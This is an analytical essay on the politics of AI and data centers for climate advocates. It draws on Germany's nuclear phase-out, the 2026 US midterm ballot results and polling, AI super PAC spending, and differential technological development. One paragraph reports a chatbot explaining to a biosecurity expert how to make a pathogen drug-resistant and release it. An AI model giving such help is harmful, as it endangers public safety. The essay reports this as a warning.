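After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They used hourly records of power plant operations and a machine-learning model to estimate how the plants would have run without it. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

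Most of the cost was the monetary value the economists assigned to early deaths from air pollution. An earlier working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, with more than 70 percent of it from deaths. According to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, that version attributed a rise of around 12 percent in local air pollution to the shift to coal. The published range is lower, but still large. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the benefits of the phase-out could exceed its costs only if policymakers greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

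So closing the reactors probably did serious harm, but this isn't evidence that it politically hurt the movement that wanted them closed. The annual cost of €3 billion to €8 billion comes to roughly €36 to €96 for each of some 83 million Germans, but nobody received a bill for it. The deaths looked like ordinary heart and lung disease, and no family could know that a closed reactor was responsible. Environmentalists would have lost votes over the harm only if it had become visible and enough voters had blamed the phase-out, connected it with the movement and cared more about it than about their other reasons for voting.

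Opposing nuclear power seems to have gained Germany's Green party support at the time. The party, which had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, roughly doubled its share of the vote in a Baden-Württemberg state election held 16 days after the Fukushima accident began. A conservative chancellor, Angela Merkel, then carried out the phase-out. Germany lost clean electricity because the campaigners succeeded, which is a different problem from campaigners losing support over their demands.

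Environmentalists may suffer delayed damage to their reputation. People who defend data centers, such as Alex Pfeiffer, now cite the reactors as a reason to distrust environmentalists about AI. This helps opponents in an argument, though nobody has shown that it changes many votes.

The comparison with AI is also weaker than it looks, because nuclear power's climate benefit was the electricity itself, while AI's is mostly indirect and has to be shown case by case. Germans still needed electricity after the reactors closed, and much of it came from coal. When a town turns down a data center, no coal plant has to start up to replace it, and demand for power may be lower than it would have been. Turning one down could still raise emissions if the developer moved to a place with a dirtier grid, as Colorado's labor coalition feared. It could also raise them if AI cut more emissions elsewhere than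 its data centers caused, but estimates of that are disputed.

### Doubts about the future on offer

Degrowth writers, who want rich countries to produce and consume less, doubt that the optimists' future is physically possible, however many people find it attractive. Kohei Saito, author of *Slow Down: The Degrowth Manifesto*, was once more hopeful about technology but has "abandoned the possibility of green growth" (quoted by Fontanella-Khan). He believes that wanting more, as "more" is understood today, will lead to ecological catastrophe.

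One version of the objection is about money. *‘An Ecomodernist Manifesto’*, a reply to the manifesto of the same name published on Resilience, a site about life after fossil fuels, argues that the manifesto misreads *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of whether economic expansion could continue. On its reading, the study's limit was capital, because a growing economy has to spend more and more on maintaining what it has built and coping with pollution, until nothing is left to invest. If that is right, a society that wants both new power lines and new data centers may have to choose between them, and caution about AI could be part of a credible climate plan.

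Others object to the optimists' values. The manifesto promises to save nature along with civilization, but Crist (2015) argues that its human-centered outlook determines which developments it says people must pursue. In *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023), a response to Marc Andreessen's own manifesto for technology, Jag Bhalla and Nathan Robinson argue that blind faith in markets and technology justifies the power of elites and encourages indifference to suffering. The climate scientist Kevin Anderson similarly complains that faith in future technology gives governments an excuse for delay.

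The optimists can answer some of these objections. Solar power has become far cheaper, and Fontanella-Khan is right that replacing fossil fuels need not mean giving up the services they provide. But cheaper equipment has not yet put the world on course to meet its climate goals. The degrowth writers find the optimists' plan unbelievable because of natural limits, but their own plan has a political problem. If voters and poor countries refuse to accept less, as the ecomodernists expect, a program of lower consumption will not happen even if it would work.

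Neither accusation depends on AI. Someone can reject degrowth, want reactors and solar farms everywhere, and still think AI companies are moving too fast.

### Why the left stopped praising automation

The left has often been enthusiastic about machines. Strange Matters' *Can Technology Save Us?* traces the hope that science would free people from oppression through the left's history, from the French Revolution to the Soviet Union, and particularly among Marxists. In the 1970s, the feminist Shulamith Firestone imagined automation ending housework. As recently as 2015, *Inventing the Future*, by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, called for full automation and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, so that people could work less without becoming poorer.

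Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, is not under public control, though it might seem to be what they were waiting for. In *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making in Europe, asked Williams why the left has not adopted it. Williams replied that a left-wing version of full automation would require the public to control the technology, presumably through the state. Without that control, a worker whose employer buys an AI system has no guarantee of a shorter week and may lose the job.

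German party programs show how little is left of the earlier ambition. In 2024 the Social Democrats declared that productivity gains from digital technology should reduce working time, but by 2025 they had dropped the phrase. Die Linke, a party further to the left, asked for the benefits of AI and robotics to be divided fairly, but at the very end of a 60-page manifesto. Tobias Woelki, a Die Linke official who specializes in digital issues, told Kayser-Bril that the party had concentrated on discrimination, surveillance and management by algorithm because these were more tangible. More recently it has also focused on who owns the technology.

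Kayser-Bril also argued that generative AI could not replace people on any meaningful scale, so there was no abundance to share. This claim comes close to dismissing the technology, and it has become much less convincing as AI systems have taken on much more skilled work. The argument about ownership has held up better, because it becomes more pressing as the systems improve. Kayser-Bril suggests that public ownership of AI might be more like taking responsibility for nuclear waste than controlling nuclear energy, since the public would take on the industry's harms along with any gains.

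If the main objection to AI is who owns it, the optimists have misunderstood at least part of the left. A party that distrusts the companies behind AI can still fully trust a publicly owned wind farm. In *La gauche face à l'IA*, the French magazine Socialter describes a left that has swung between blissful enthusiasm for technology and fierce hostility to it, and several recent books that look for another approach.

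People who are not enthusiastic about AI can also want a better future. Lewis (2026) wrote in an April column, *I have always seen myself as ‘progressive’*, that it was time to hit the brakes on AI. In the same column, Lewis complained that progressives were "shooting blanks" while the populist right gained ground and the world rushed into automation.

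## The argument that caution about AI wins support, and the votes of 2026

Many campaigners believe that caution about AI wins progressives far more supporters than it loses, and they can cite many results from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Democrats who had promised to restrict data centers won even in Texas, and voters in dozens of towns chose bans and limits. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) summed up the message to politicians as "Regulate data centers or lose hard" in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, written for More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization.

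According to this argument, people who agree about little else can oppose the same data center. A farmer may worry about the well, a family about its electricity bill, and an environmentalist about the gas plant next door. A movement that takes up their complaints reaches people it could not have reached by talking about the climate, and candidates who take them up can win votes outside their own party. Climate groups that had been losing in Washington also get local fights they can win.

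Conservative ranchers and farmers did end up on the same side as left-leaning environmental groups when developers looked for land deeper in the countryside, according to Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*. In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter, and the Center for Biological Diversity challenged the state's approval of wells to supply it with water. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family who was running for county office as a Republican, said farmers were worried about water too. Black environmental organizers had already waged this fight for years, as Mahoney (2026) points out in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

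The timing was good for climate activists. Within six months of the Green New Deal Network's closure, the number of organizations demanding a national moratorium had more than doubled. Activity has revived, but a rancher who wins a fight over wells may then stop campaigning.

Climate Power wanted Democrats to turn the backlash against data centers into votes. The Sierra Club, the League of Conservation Voters and the political arm of the Center for American Progress founded the communications group, according to Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026). In August 2026 it sent a memo to the party's main campaign committees and, by its own account, to nearly every Democrat being discussed as a 2028 presidential candidate. Axios reported that Climate Power described public opinion on data centers as "cratering" and urged Democrats to blame Trump and the Republicans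 for giving the industry "a blank check". It advised the party to unite in demanding that technology companies pay their own way, that data centers run on clean energy, and that communities have a real say. It left open whether the party should also back a temporary moratorium.

The obvious difficulty with this plan was that Republican candidates were proposing restrictions too, and the White House agreed that companies should not pass their costs on to consumers. Jesse Lee, a senior adviser to Climate Power, replied that Trump's support for the industry would hurt Republicans whatever they said themselves.

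### The moratorium bill and its critics

Climate Power wanted the issue to belong to one party. At least one supporter of a moratorium feared exactly that.

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. It would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes federal protections for workers, consumers and the environment. *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, a New Republic essay by a writer who lives in a rural North Carolina county, welcomes the idea but argues that the bill relies too heavily on the language of wealth redistribution, job losses and climate justice. Local opponents talk about water, land and electricity, and above all about who gets to decide.

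Many of them are not progressives. A Republican state representative led a bipartisan push for a moratorium in Michigan, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed letting Florida communities limit construction, and the Missouri Farm Bureau has argued that rural people should control what happens on farmland. The author warns that if rural conservatives start to feel that the cause is somebody else's, they will leave and the coalition will break.

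So far there is little sign that sponsorship by two famous progressives has turned conservatives against a national moratorium. Josh Hawley supports one. In Wisconsin's race for governor, the Democrat, David Crowley, had opposed any moratorium but came to support one under pressure from the Republican candidate, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). But many conservatives probably encountered the idea through a dispute in their own county, and may never have looked at the bill.

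If the objection is right and the coalition holds together because its members keep to water, land and local control, climate groups will find it hard to enlist them for climate policy, since bringing up the climate could split the coalition.

States have moved faster than Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul put a one-year ban on large data centers in New York. Ocasio-Cortez praised it, although her own bill would go further. Of 34 candidates for governor who won in November, 32 support stronger rules of some kind and 12 support bans or moratoriums, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks the issue for a security consultancy. Slade and colleagues, apparently using a stricter test, count six winners who want a moratorium. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of the country's planned capacity.

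### What people told pollsters

More Americans oppose than favor a data center near them, but the margin depends on how pollsters ask. In the spring of 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose a local data center, a figure that Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) also cites. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,003 registered voters in which only 44 percent were opposed and 35 percent were in favor. One likely reason for the gap is that 22 percent of these voters said they were not sure.

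The same voters supported building data centers somewhere in the United States, by 43 percent to 34 percent. In April, at least, many people objected to the location more than to the technology. Higher utility bills were among the top three concerns for 38 percent of Global Strategy Group's respondents, strain on local water for 27 percent, and power outages for 25 percent. Gallup's respondents gave similar answers, and Slade and colleagues report that 72 percent cited the environment or quality of life. Hardly any opponents told Gallup they feared AI itself.

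Opinion also depends on where the electricity comes from. Voters in the April survey opposed a local data center by 9 points but supported one powered by clean energy instead of fossil fuels by 31 points. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) reported a similar gap in February, when voters supported data centers on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those on fossil fuels by 16. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, was behind both polls, and respondents were judging a hypothetical data center without one of its worst features. A real developer who promised solar power would still need land and water. Even so, most rural voters in counties that had already fought over a data center said they would support one that ran on clean energy.

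A September survey found Americans more concerned about AI's environmental effects than a year earlier, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). In NBC's exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

### The November elections

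Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, a victory that *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) calls a "blue tsunami". They also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one.

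Texas is the campaigners' favorite example. Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of data center construction and promising a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected as the state's agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers had been critical because ranchers everywhere feared for their water.

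But Abbott had turned against the industry too. He had ordered regulators to make sure data centers were not raising Texans' bills, and on September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for them. Texans who wanted fewer data centers could have kept supporting him, unless they thought, reasonably, that he had helped cause the problem.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Husted had sponsored a bill to keep consumers from paying for data centers' grid upgrades, but it failed to pass. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran ads against "Data Center Darline" and beat Senator Darline Graham by 51.1 percent to 46.7.

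### Counting the local measures

Local ballot measures let people vote on data centers directly, so their results are clearer evidence of public opinion on the issue than the result of a race for governor. Ohio held 21 such measures. Towns such as Granville and Urbana banned all data centers, while Defiance and Sunbury banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. In Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents approved a ban and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

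Reports differ on the national totals. Stanciuc and Trapnell both count 41 measures in ten states and say that opponents of data centers won all but one. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says they won all but two. Slade and colleagues, writing a week after the vote, count 47 measures and say that 44 passed. Elsewhere in the same article, they say that all but one passed and that eight were still being counted.

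Much of the difference probably comes from what people include and when they stopped counting. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), covers advisory questions and zoning referendums as well as bans, so its list is longer than a narrower one would be. The word "passed" is also confusing here, because some questions in Illinois, Nevada and New Jersey asked voters to welcome data centers, and opponents won by voting them down. In the exception that Stanciuc and Trapnell name, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review of industrial projects in general, which was not much of a victory for the data center industry. On any of these counts, opponents won at least 93 percent of the contests.

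These were lopsided votes in small places. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes on the local measures, an average of roughly 5,700 per measure. About 205,000 of those votes, or 77 percent, were for some restriction. More than 100 million Americans vote in a typical recent midterm, so the local total equals fewer than three votes for every thousand midterm voters.

Towns are likely to hold such a vote where somebody has proposed a data center or residents expect a proposal, so the places that voted were also not a random sample. Global Strategy Group found that 34 percent of rural voters in counties with a dispute had a favorable view of data centers and 46 percent had an unfavorable one, compared with 39 and 35 percent nationally. The measures are strong evidence of how communities react when a data center becomes a local issue, but weaker evidence of opinion elsewhere.

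### The AI industry's money

The industry spent heavily on the same elections, with little success. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investors who endorsed Trump in 2024, gave it $25 million each. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

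Two super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Graham in South Carolina, the industry's largest expenditure on a competitive general election, and Andrews used the spending against her. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October AI super PACs were changing their tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

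Party explains the results at least as well as the idea that voters punished the industry's friends and rewarded its critics. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans with support from either network lost. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, while Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer.

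The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City, where both candidates belonged to the same party, so party loyalty could not decide the outcome. Public First spent about $15 million to help Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

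### How many votes data centers moved

Most voters opposed data centers, and many of them voted for Democrats. It is harder to show that they voted for Democrats because they opposed data centers, since Democrats had a good year almost everywhere. Most voters appeared exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey in which about four in ten respondents named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy.

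In NBC's October poll, 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. In its exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These figures are compatible because a voter can name only one top issue but can call any number of issues major. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, argues that the 3 percent understates their political effect. Voters mainly fear that data centers will raise electricity prices, and the cost of living was the leading concern in the October poll.

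The most favorable evidence for this argument comes from Climate Power, which commissioned or cited several polls during the campaign. Its last one, by Hart Research, found that voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats to Republicans on data centers by 21 points. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that, according to the group, neither party had an advantage in August. If so, the Democrats' advertising probably helped them gain voters' trust on the issue. But people can prefer a party on one issue and vote on another. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

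Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their advertising, however, tended to do worse than other Democrats, according to figures that Reason cites. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult races were the most likely to try the message. Before the election, campaign operatives from both parties had told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly.

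Newsweek claims a stronger link. It rates every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. But all the defeated boosters it names are Republicans, and Republicans are much friendlier to data centers than Democrats are, averaging 3.64 on that part of the scorecard against 1.97 for Democrats. In a Democratic wave, the losers would be friendlier to data centers than the winners even if no voter cared about the subject.

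The useful comparison is with Republicans who won competitive races, but Newsweek does not report what share of all Republicans in competitive seats were boosters. If the share was 80 percent, 12 of the 15 losers would be boosters on average, and chance alone would produce 13 or more about 40 percent of the time. If it was only 50 percent, chance would produce 13 or more less than once in 200 elections, and Newsweek's finding would be important.

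Slade and colleagues make a similar mistake. They count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who ran on a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took a seat from the other party. Readers cannot tell whether the promise helped without knowing how many candidates made it and lost.

The elections do show that Democrats could oppose data centers and win, even in places where a cautious strategist would have advised against it. In April, Third Way had called a moratorium misguided, and seven months later a candidate who promised one became governor-elect of Texas. Apart from the hint in the advertising figures, there is little evidence that Democrats lost votes over the issue. They may have lost other support, such as the goodwill of building trades unions, whose members were still defending data centers at town meetings.

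### Which warnings voters heard

Most of what candidates told voters about AI in 2026 concerned buildings, bills and water. A town that bans data centers above 25 megawatts has not taken a position on whether AI could escape human control. NBC's 56 percent is also weak evidence of concern about AI itself. Stanciuc says the question was about "AI and data centers" and Reason says it was about "AI data centers", and neither wording separates fear of the technology from annoyance at an electricity bill.

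Warnings about catastrophic risk had no comparable test. Both leading candidates in the New York primary campaigned on AI safety, so presumably neither thought it would put off local Democrats. Stanciuc also mentions earlier polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio prioritized AI safety over the AI race. But "safety" can mean anything from protecting children from harmful chatbots to preventing human extinction. The two parties' average positions on safety are close on Newsweek's scorecard, so voters had less of a choice on safety than on data centers.

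Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, expects the revolt against data centers to look in a few years like the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", but the campaign that preceded his forecast was about a narrower issue. Unlike these elections, framing experiments can isolate the effect of a warning about catastrophe, because researchers show different warnings to randomly chosen groups.

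### What climate policy gained

A Democratic Congress should be friendlier to climate policy, whatever brought it about, but Trump can veto its bills until January 2029. States can act sooner. Climate Power counts at least 14 sitting Democratic governors who have acted or proposed rules to make data centers use clean energy and cover their own costs, and nine newly elected ones who promised similar measures. Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger's framework would give priority grid access to data centers that invest in clean power. Michigan, Oregon and Minnesota have passed laws to keep electricity demand from undermining their existing requirements for emissions-free power by 2040.

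Rules like these would turn hostility to data centers into orders for wind and solar farms. A moratorium would not, though it could avoid emissions from gas plants that would otherwise be built. The two policies also attract different people. Global Strategy Group found that the promise of clean energy won over liberal Democrats, college-educated women and people of color, adding them to the men and less conservative Republicans who already supported data centers. Many of the ranchers and rural conservatives in the backlash joined to stop the project altogether, though some of them might accept a cleaner one.

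Voters seem able to dislike one technology and like another. In the Hart poll, battleground voters' net rating, the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one, was minus 41 for data centers and plus 53 for solar energy. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have one overall level of confidence in technology, which attacks on AI reduce. However, voters who approve of solar power in general may still oppose a proposal to build it next door.

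In 2025, two Democrats had already won seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's electric utilities, by promising more renewable energy and curbs on data centers. The New Republic's *Democrats Just Realized They Have a Winning Climate Message* calls this the party's first victory in a nonfederal statewide election there in almost 20 years. It is unclear from the result which promise won more votes, or whether Georgians were mainly angry with the party in power. But making both promises did not stop the candidates from winning, and they now help decide which power plants Georgia's largest utility may build.

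## The argument for caution about AI and speed on clean energy

The two Georgia regulators promised voters more renewable energy and curbs on data centers in the same campaign. Some strategists think progressives should make this a deliberate strategy everywhere, judging each technology by its effects without needing one attitude to technology in general. They would speed up technologies that reduce danger and hold back those that add to it.

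In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect people from other inventions. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that Bostrom offered it as an alternative to slowing all technological progress.

Bostrom was pessimistic about bans because, in a world of many independent governments and companies, somebody will probably develop any feasible technology that could make a lot of money. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation of a ban on self-copying machines that attack living things could wipe out humanity. Governments have more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and in what order, than over whether they arrive at all. For example, they can fund vaccines and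 sensors and delay biological weapons, so that the defenses exist first.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for slowing a dangerous technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. In its model, society learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing it is risky because nobody can undo it, but waiting delays benefits that people want sooner. A speed limit that adjusts to new evidence preserves the option to stop later. This reasoning hardly applies to a solar farm, because its owner can dismantle it.

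Speeding up protective technologies may not be enough by itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defenses against advanced AI, because they would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and some weapons may be much easier to build than to stop. Clean energy would not protect a country from an AI system that escapes human control.

### Sorting four technologies

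Bostrom's principle favors speeding up both solar farms and AI weather models. A solar farm is easy to classify because it replaces coal and gas and cannot escape human control. An AI weather model, which is trained on past weather to forecast the next few days, is nearly as easy to classify. It can help a grid operator prepare for a windless evening or a town prepare for a flood, and it cannot write malicious software.

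It is much harder to decide whether to accelerate or delay frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to arrive early because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now want to accelerate it, but also finds it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop its defenses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts advanced AI among the technologies to delay, though not for centuries, because other dangerous inventions would arrive in the meantime. People can therefore accept the principle and still disagree about advanced AI, the technology that matters most here.

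A gas-powered data center adds to warming regardless of what its computers are used for. *Data Center Emissions* (Nelder, 2026) cites a study finding that, at the upper end of its estimate, planned American data centers could add 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, equal to 45 percent of the emissions of the country's entire electric power industry. Replacing the gas with clean power would remove much of the climate objection to these data centers. The objection to using them to train dangerous AI would remain, but there was never much objection to using them to forecast the weather.

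Some climate organizations therefore want conditions on the electricity AI uses, though these would not make the AI itself safer. In *The U.S. needs a clean energy standard for AI data centers* (2026), Matt Piotrowski of the consultancy Climate Advisers responds to the midterms by proposing a national rule. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI hyperscalers* (2026) calls for the companies that run the largest data centers to use clean energy and to help the new energy system grow faster than AI's demand for power. Its contributors include people from Oxford Net Zero and the Swedish group Klimatkollen.

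The principle also does little to stop people from misjudging which technologies are dangerous. Germany's anti-nuclear campaigners could have described their program as slowing a dangerous technology and speeding up a safe one, but coal replaced much of the lost electricity. Nielsen's example is geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate. Bostrom has warned against forms of it that individuals could carry out alone, while others see geoengineering as protection against warming. Nielsen advises asking independent judges and repeating the assessment regularly, which would be hard for a campaign that has spent years calling a technology dangerous.

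### Dismissing AI and warning about it

Two prominent critics of the left think it loses by dismissing AI. In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that the left treats AI as something to hate, mock and ignore. The essay quotes four left-leaning magazines, including The Nation and n+1, to show how widely writers share the view that chatbots merely predict the next word. Kagan-Kans compares this view to a favorite argument of climate deniers, that carbon dioxide can't matter much because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. That sounds plausible until someone explains how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Similarly, knowing that a chatbot works by predicting the next word doesn't tell us how much it can do.

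Kagan-Kans lists several political disadvantages of not taking AI seriously. People who expect the AI bubble to burst see no need to regulate or prepare, and whoever takes up a major problem first gets to set the terms of the debate. Democrats may also fall behind as campaigners, since 44 percent of Republican political consultants use AI daily for work, compared with 28 percent of Democratic ones. None of this measures lost votes. Kagan-Kans exempts several politicians from the criticism, including Bernie Sanders and Alex Bores, the New York candidate who campaigned on AI safety. Bores said that constituents who brought up AI were worried about what it could do. The essay therefore supports taking AI seriously and gives progressives no reason to stop warning about it.

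Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Merchant pointed to polls in which Americans were more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, successful campaigns against data centers, and state laws. The public had also cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI to undermine their jobs. Merchant gave the left only part of the credit, because the heads of AI companies had themselves done so much to alarm people. After the midterms, in *A generative election* (2026), Merchant cited an analysis finding that Democrats had aired ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races.

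Merchant's examples show that caution is popular, but they do little to support dismissing AI as useless. The strikers worried about AI because studios might find it useful, and Merchant granted in an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization, that it can write code. He rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, and argues that people and corporations direct the harm it does. But a warning can attract supporters whether or not it is true, and in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), he suggests that the fear of extermination may help a movement against large technology companies.

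Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy says that whether AI will soon match human intelligence makes no political difference, because AI is already changing society. Dismissing AI is a liability because nobody can build a persuasive program around a technology they have called unimportant. But Bracy also criticizes the left for focusing its warnings on corporate power and "algorithmic bias" when many people are worried about their children, their relationships and what makes them human. Bracy thinks the right addresses those worries better and that progressives don't describe what AI done well would look like. This is an organizer's judgment, not backed by polling, though it is consistent with Merchant's admission that the industry did much of the persuading itself.

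By September 2026, the dismissal of AI risk by some on the left was dividing the movement over one of its own proposals. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the country had strict safety rules. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, describes left-wing writers calling such fears bogus, or "criti-hype", meaning criticism that flatters the industry by exaggerating its power. Phillips replies that a warning can be wrong about timing even when the danger is real. Many of the regulators and researchers now raising the alarm have no stake in AI companies. The planned bill is a fairly pure example of "slow this", since it targets dangerous AI research and does not restrict power lines.

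### Why Bregman wants warnings and faster permits

In his 2026 essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman gives one of the left's gravest warnings about AI and also demands that data centers be built faster. He argues that "AI denial" is now a problem on the left, as climate denial once was on the right. He describes a chatbot that explained to a Stanford biosecurity expert how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it on a public transit system. He worries most about who will hold power. Democracies developed, he argues, partly because rulers needed their subjects' taxes, labor and military service, and whoever owns machines that can replace people will need them less.

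Bregman nevertheless rejects a moratorium. If California stops data centers, he argues, companies will build them in Texas, and if Texas stops them, in Abu Dhabi, until autocracies control the technology. He proposes three other things:

- governments need their own experts to test AI systems, as Britain's AI Security Institute does;
- countries need treaties like those that limited nuclear weapons;
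- democracies, especially in Europe, need investment and fast permits for data centers.

According to Bregman, the United States has 74 percent of the world's AI computing power and Europe has less than 7 percent. He fears that Europe will lose the tax base for its welfare states if American companies take the profits from work that Europeans used to do.

His objection is strongest against local bans, because a developer can usually find another county. It is weaker against an international limit. Bregman himself notes that the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip manufacturers cannot do without, and that democracies together control several such chokepoints. Democracies could use these to enforce a slowdown as well as to gain a say in AI's development. Nielsen adds that an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is useful even if it won't stop a determined burglar.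 Opposition to nuclear power delayed some types of reactor by making them expensive to develop, without an outright ban.

Some on the left value a moratorium mainly as a bargaining tool. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls it the only leverage people have to force democratic control over AI. A moratorium would give developers a reason to accept conditions they could otherwise ignore. The tactic works only if campaigners are willing to lift the ban once they get those conditions, but many rural opponents want no data center on any terms.

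Bregman's program would be awkward for climate groups because he asks them to take AI's dangers more seriously and then help build the facilities many of them oppose. A fast permit for a data center that burns gas would add emissions, but the same permit with a firm requirement for new clean power might speed up both the data center and the clean power. Like these groups, Bregman believes that opposition alone is not a program. He wants progressives to promise a much shorter working week and give every citizen a stake in the economy's productive assets.

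### What the CleanEcon memo asks of climate advocates

CleanEcon, an American group founded in 2025 to replace fossil fuels with clean energy, has turned this position into a strategy. In a memo dated December 7, 2026, its president, Aliya Haq, argues that clean energy advocates are now part of the fight over AI whether they like it or not. In *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation*, Haq (2026) observes that clean energy is now tied to AI, but not the reverse. Data centers can run on any electricity, and by October developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. More than 1,700 gigawatts of solar, wind and storage projects were waiting in the same connection queues in 2025, though developers typically abandon many such projects.

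The first of three responsibilities Haq gives advocates is to meet new demand with clean power while protecting household bills. This would take a national grid of long-distance lines, investment in clean sources that run at any hour, and rules that make large users bring their own clean supply or cut demand when the grid is short of power. Haq considers the permitting law that Congress passed in December a significant win, partly because it makes new data centers pay the full extra cost of the grid upgrades they need. Most environmental groups opposed that law, so allies already disagree about the first part of the strategy.

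The second is to use AI to speed up clean energy. Haq mocks the idea that AI will simply solve climate change and proposes specific uses instead. AI could shorten the studies a wind farm needs before connecting to the grid, spot conflicts over a site early, and help understaffed permitting offices. It could also speed up the search for better battery materials and underground heat. These tools are meant to reduce the delays that hold back equipment already on the market.

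The third is to help shape AI's wider effects on society, even when that doesn't directly help clean energy. Haq thinks climate advocates can offer AI safety groups experience in organizing, coalition building and diplomacy. The main lesson from the climate movement is to avoid polarization, which Haq says stalled climate policy for decades. AI safety could become a partisan issue if one party talks only about the dangers and the other rushes to pursue the benefits.

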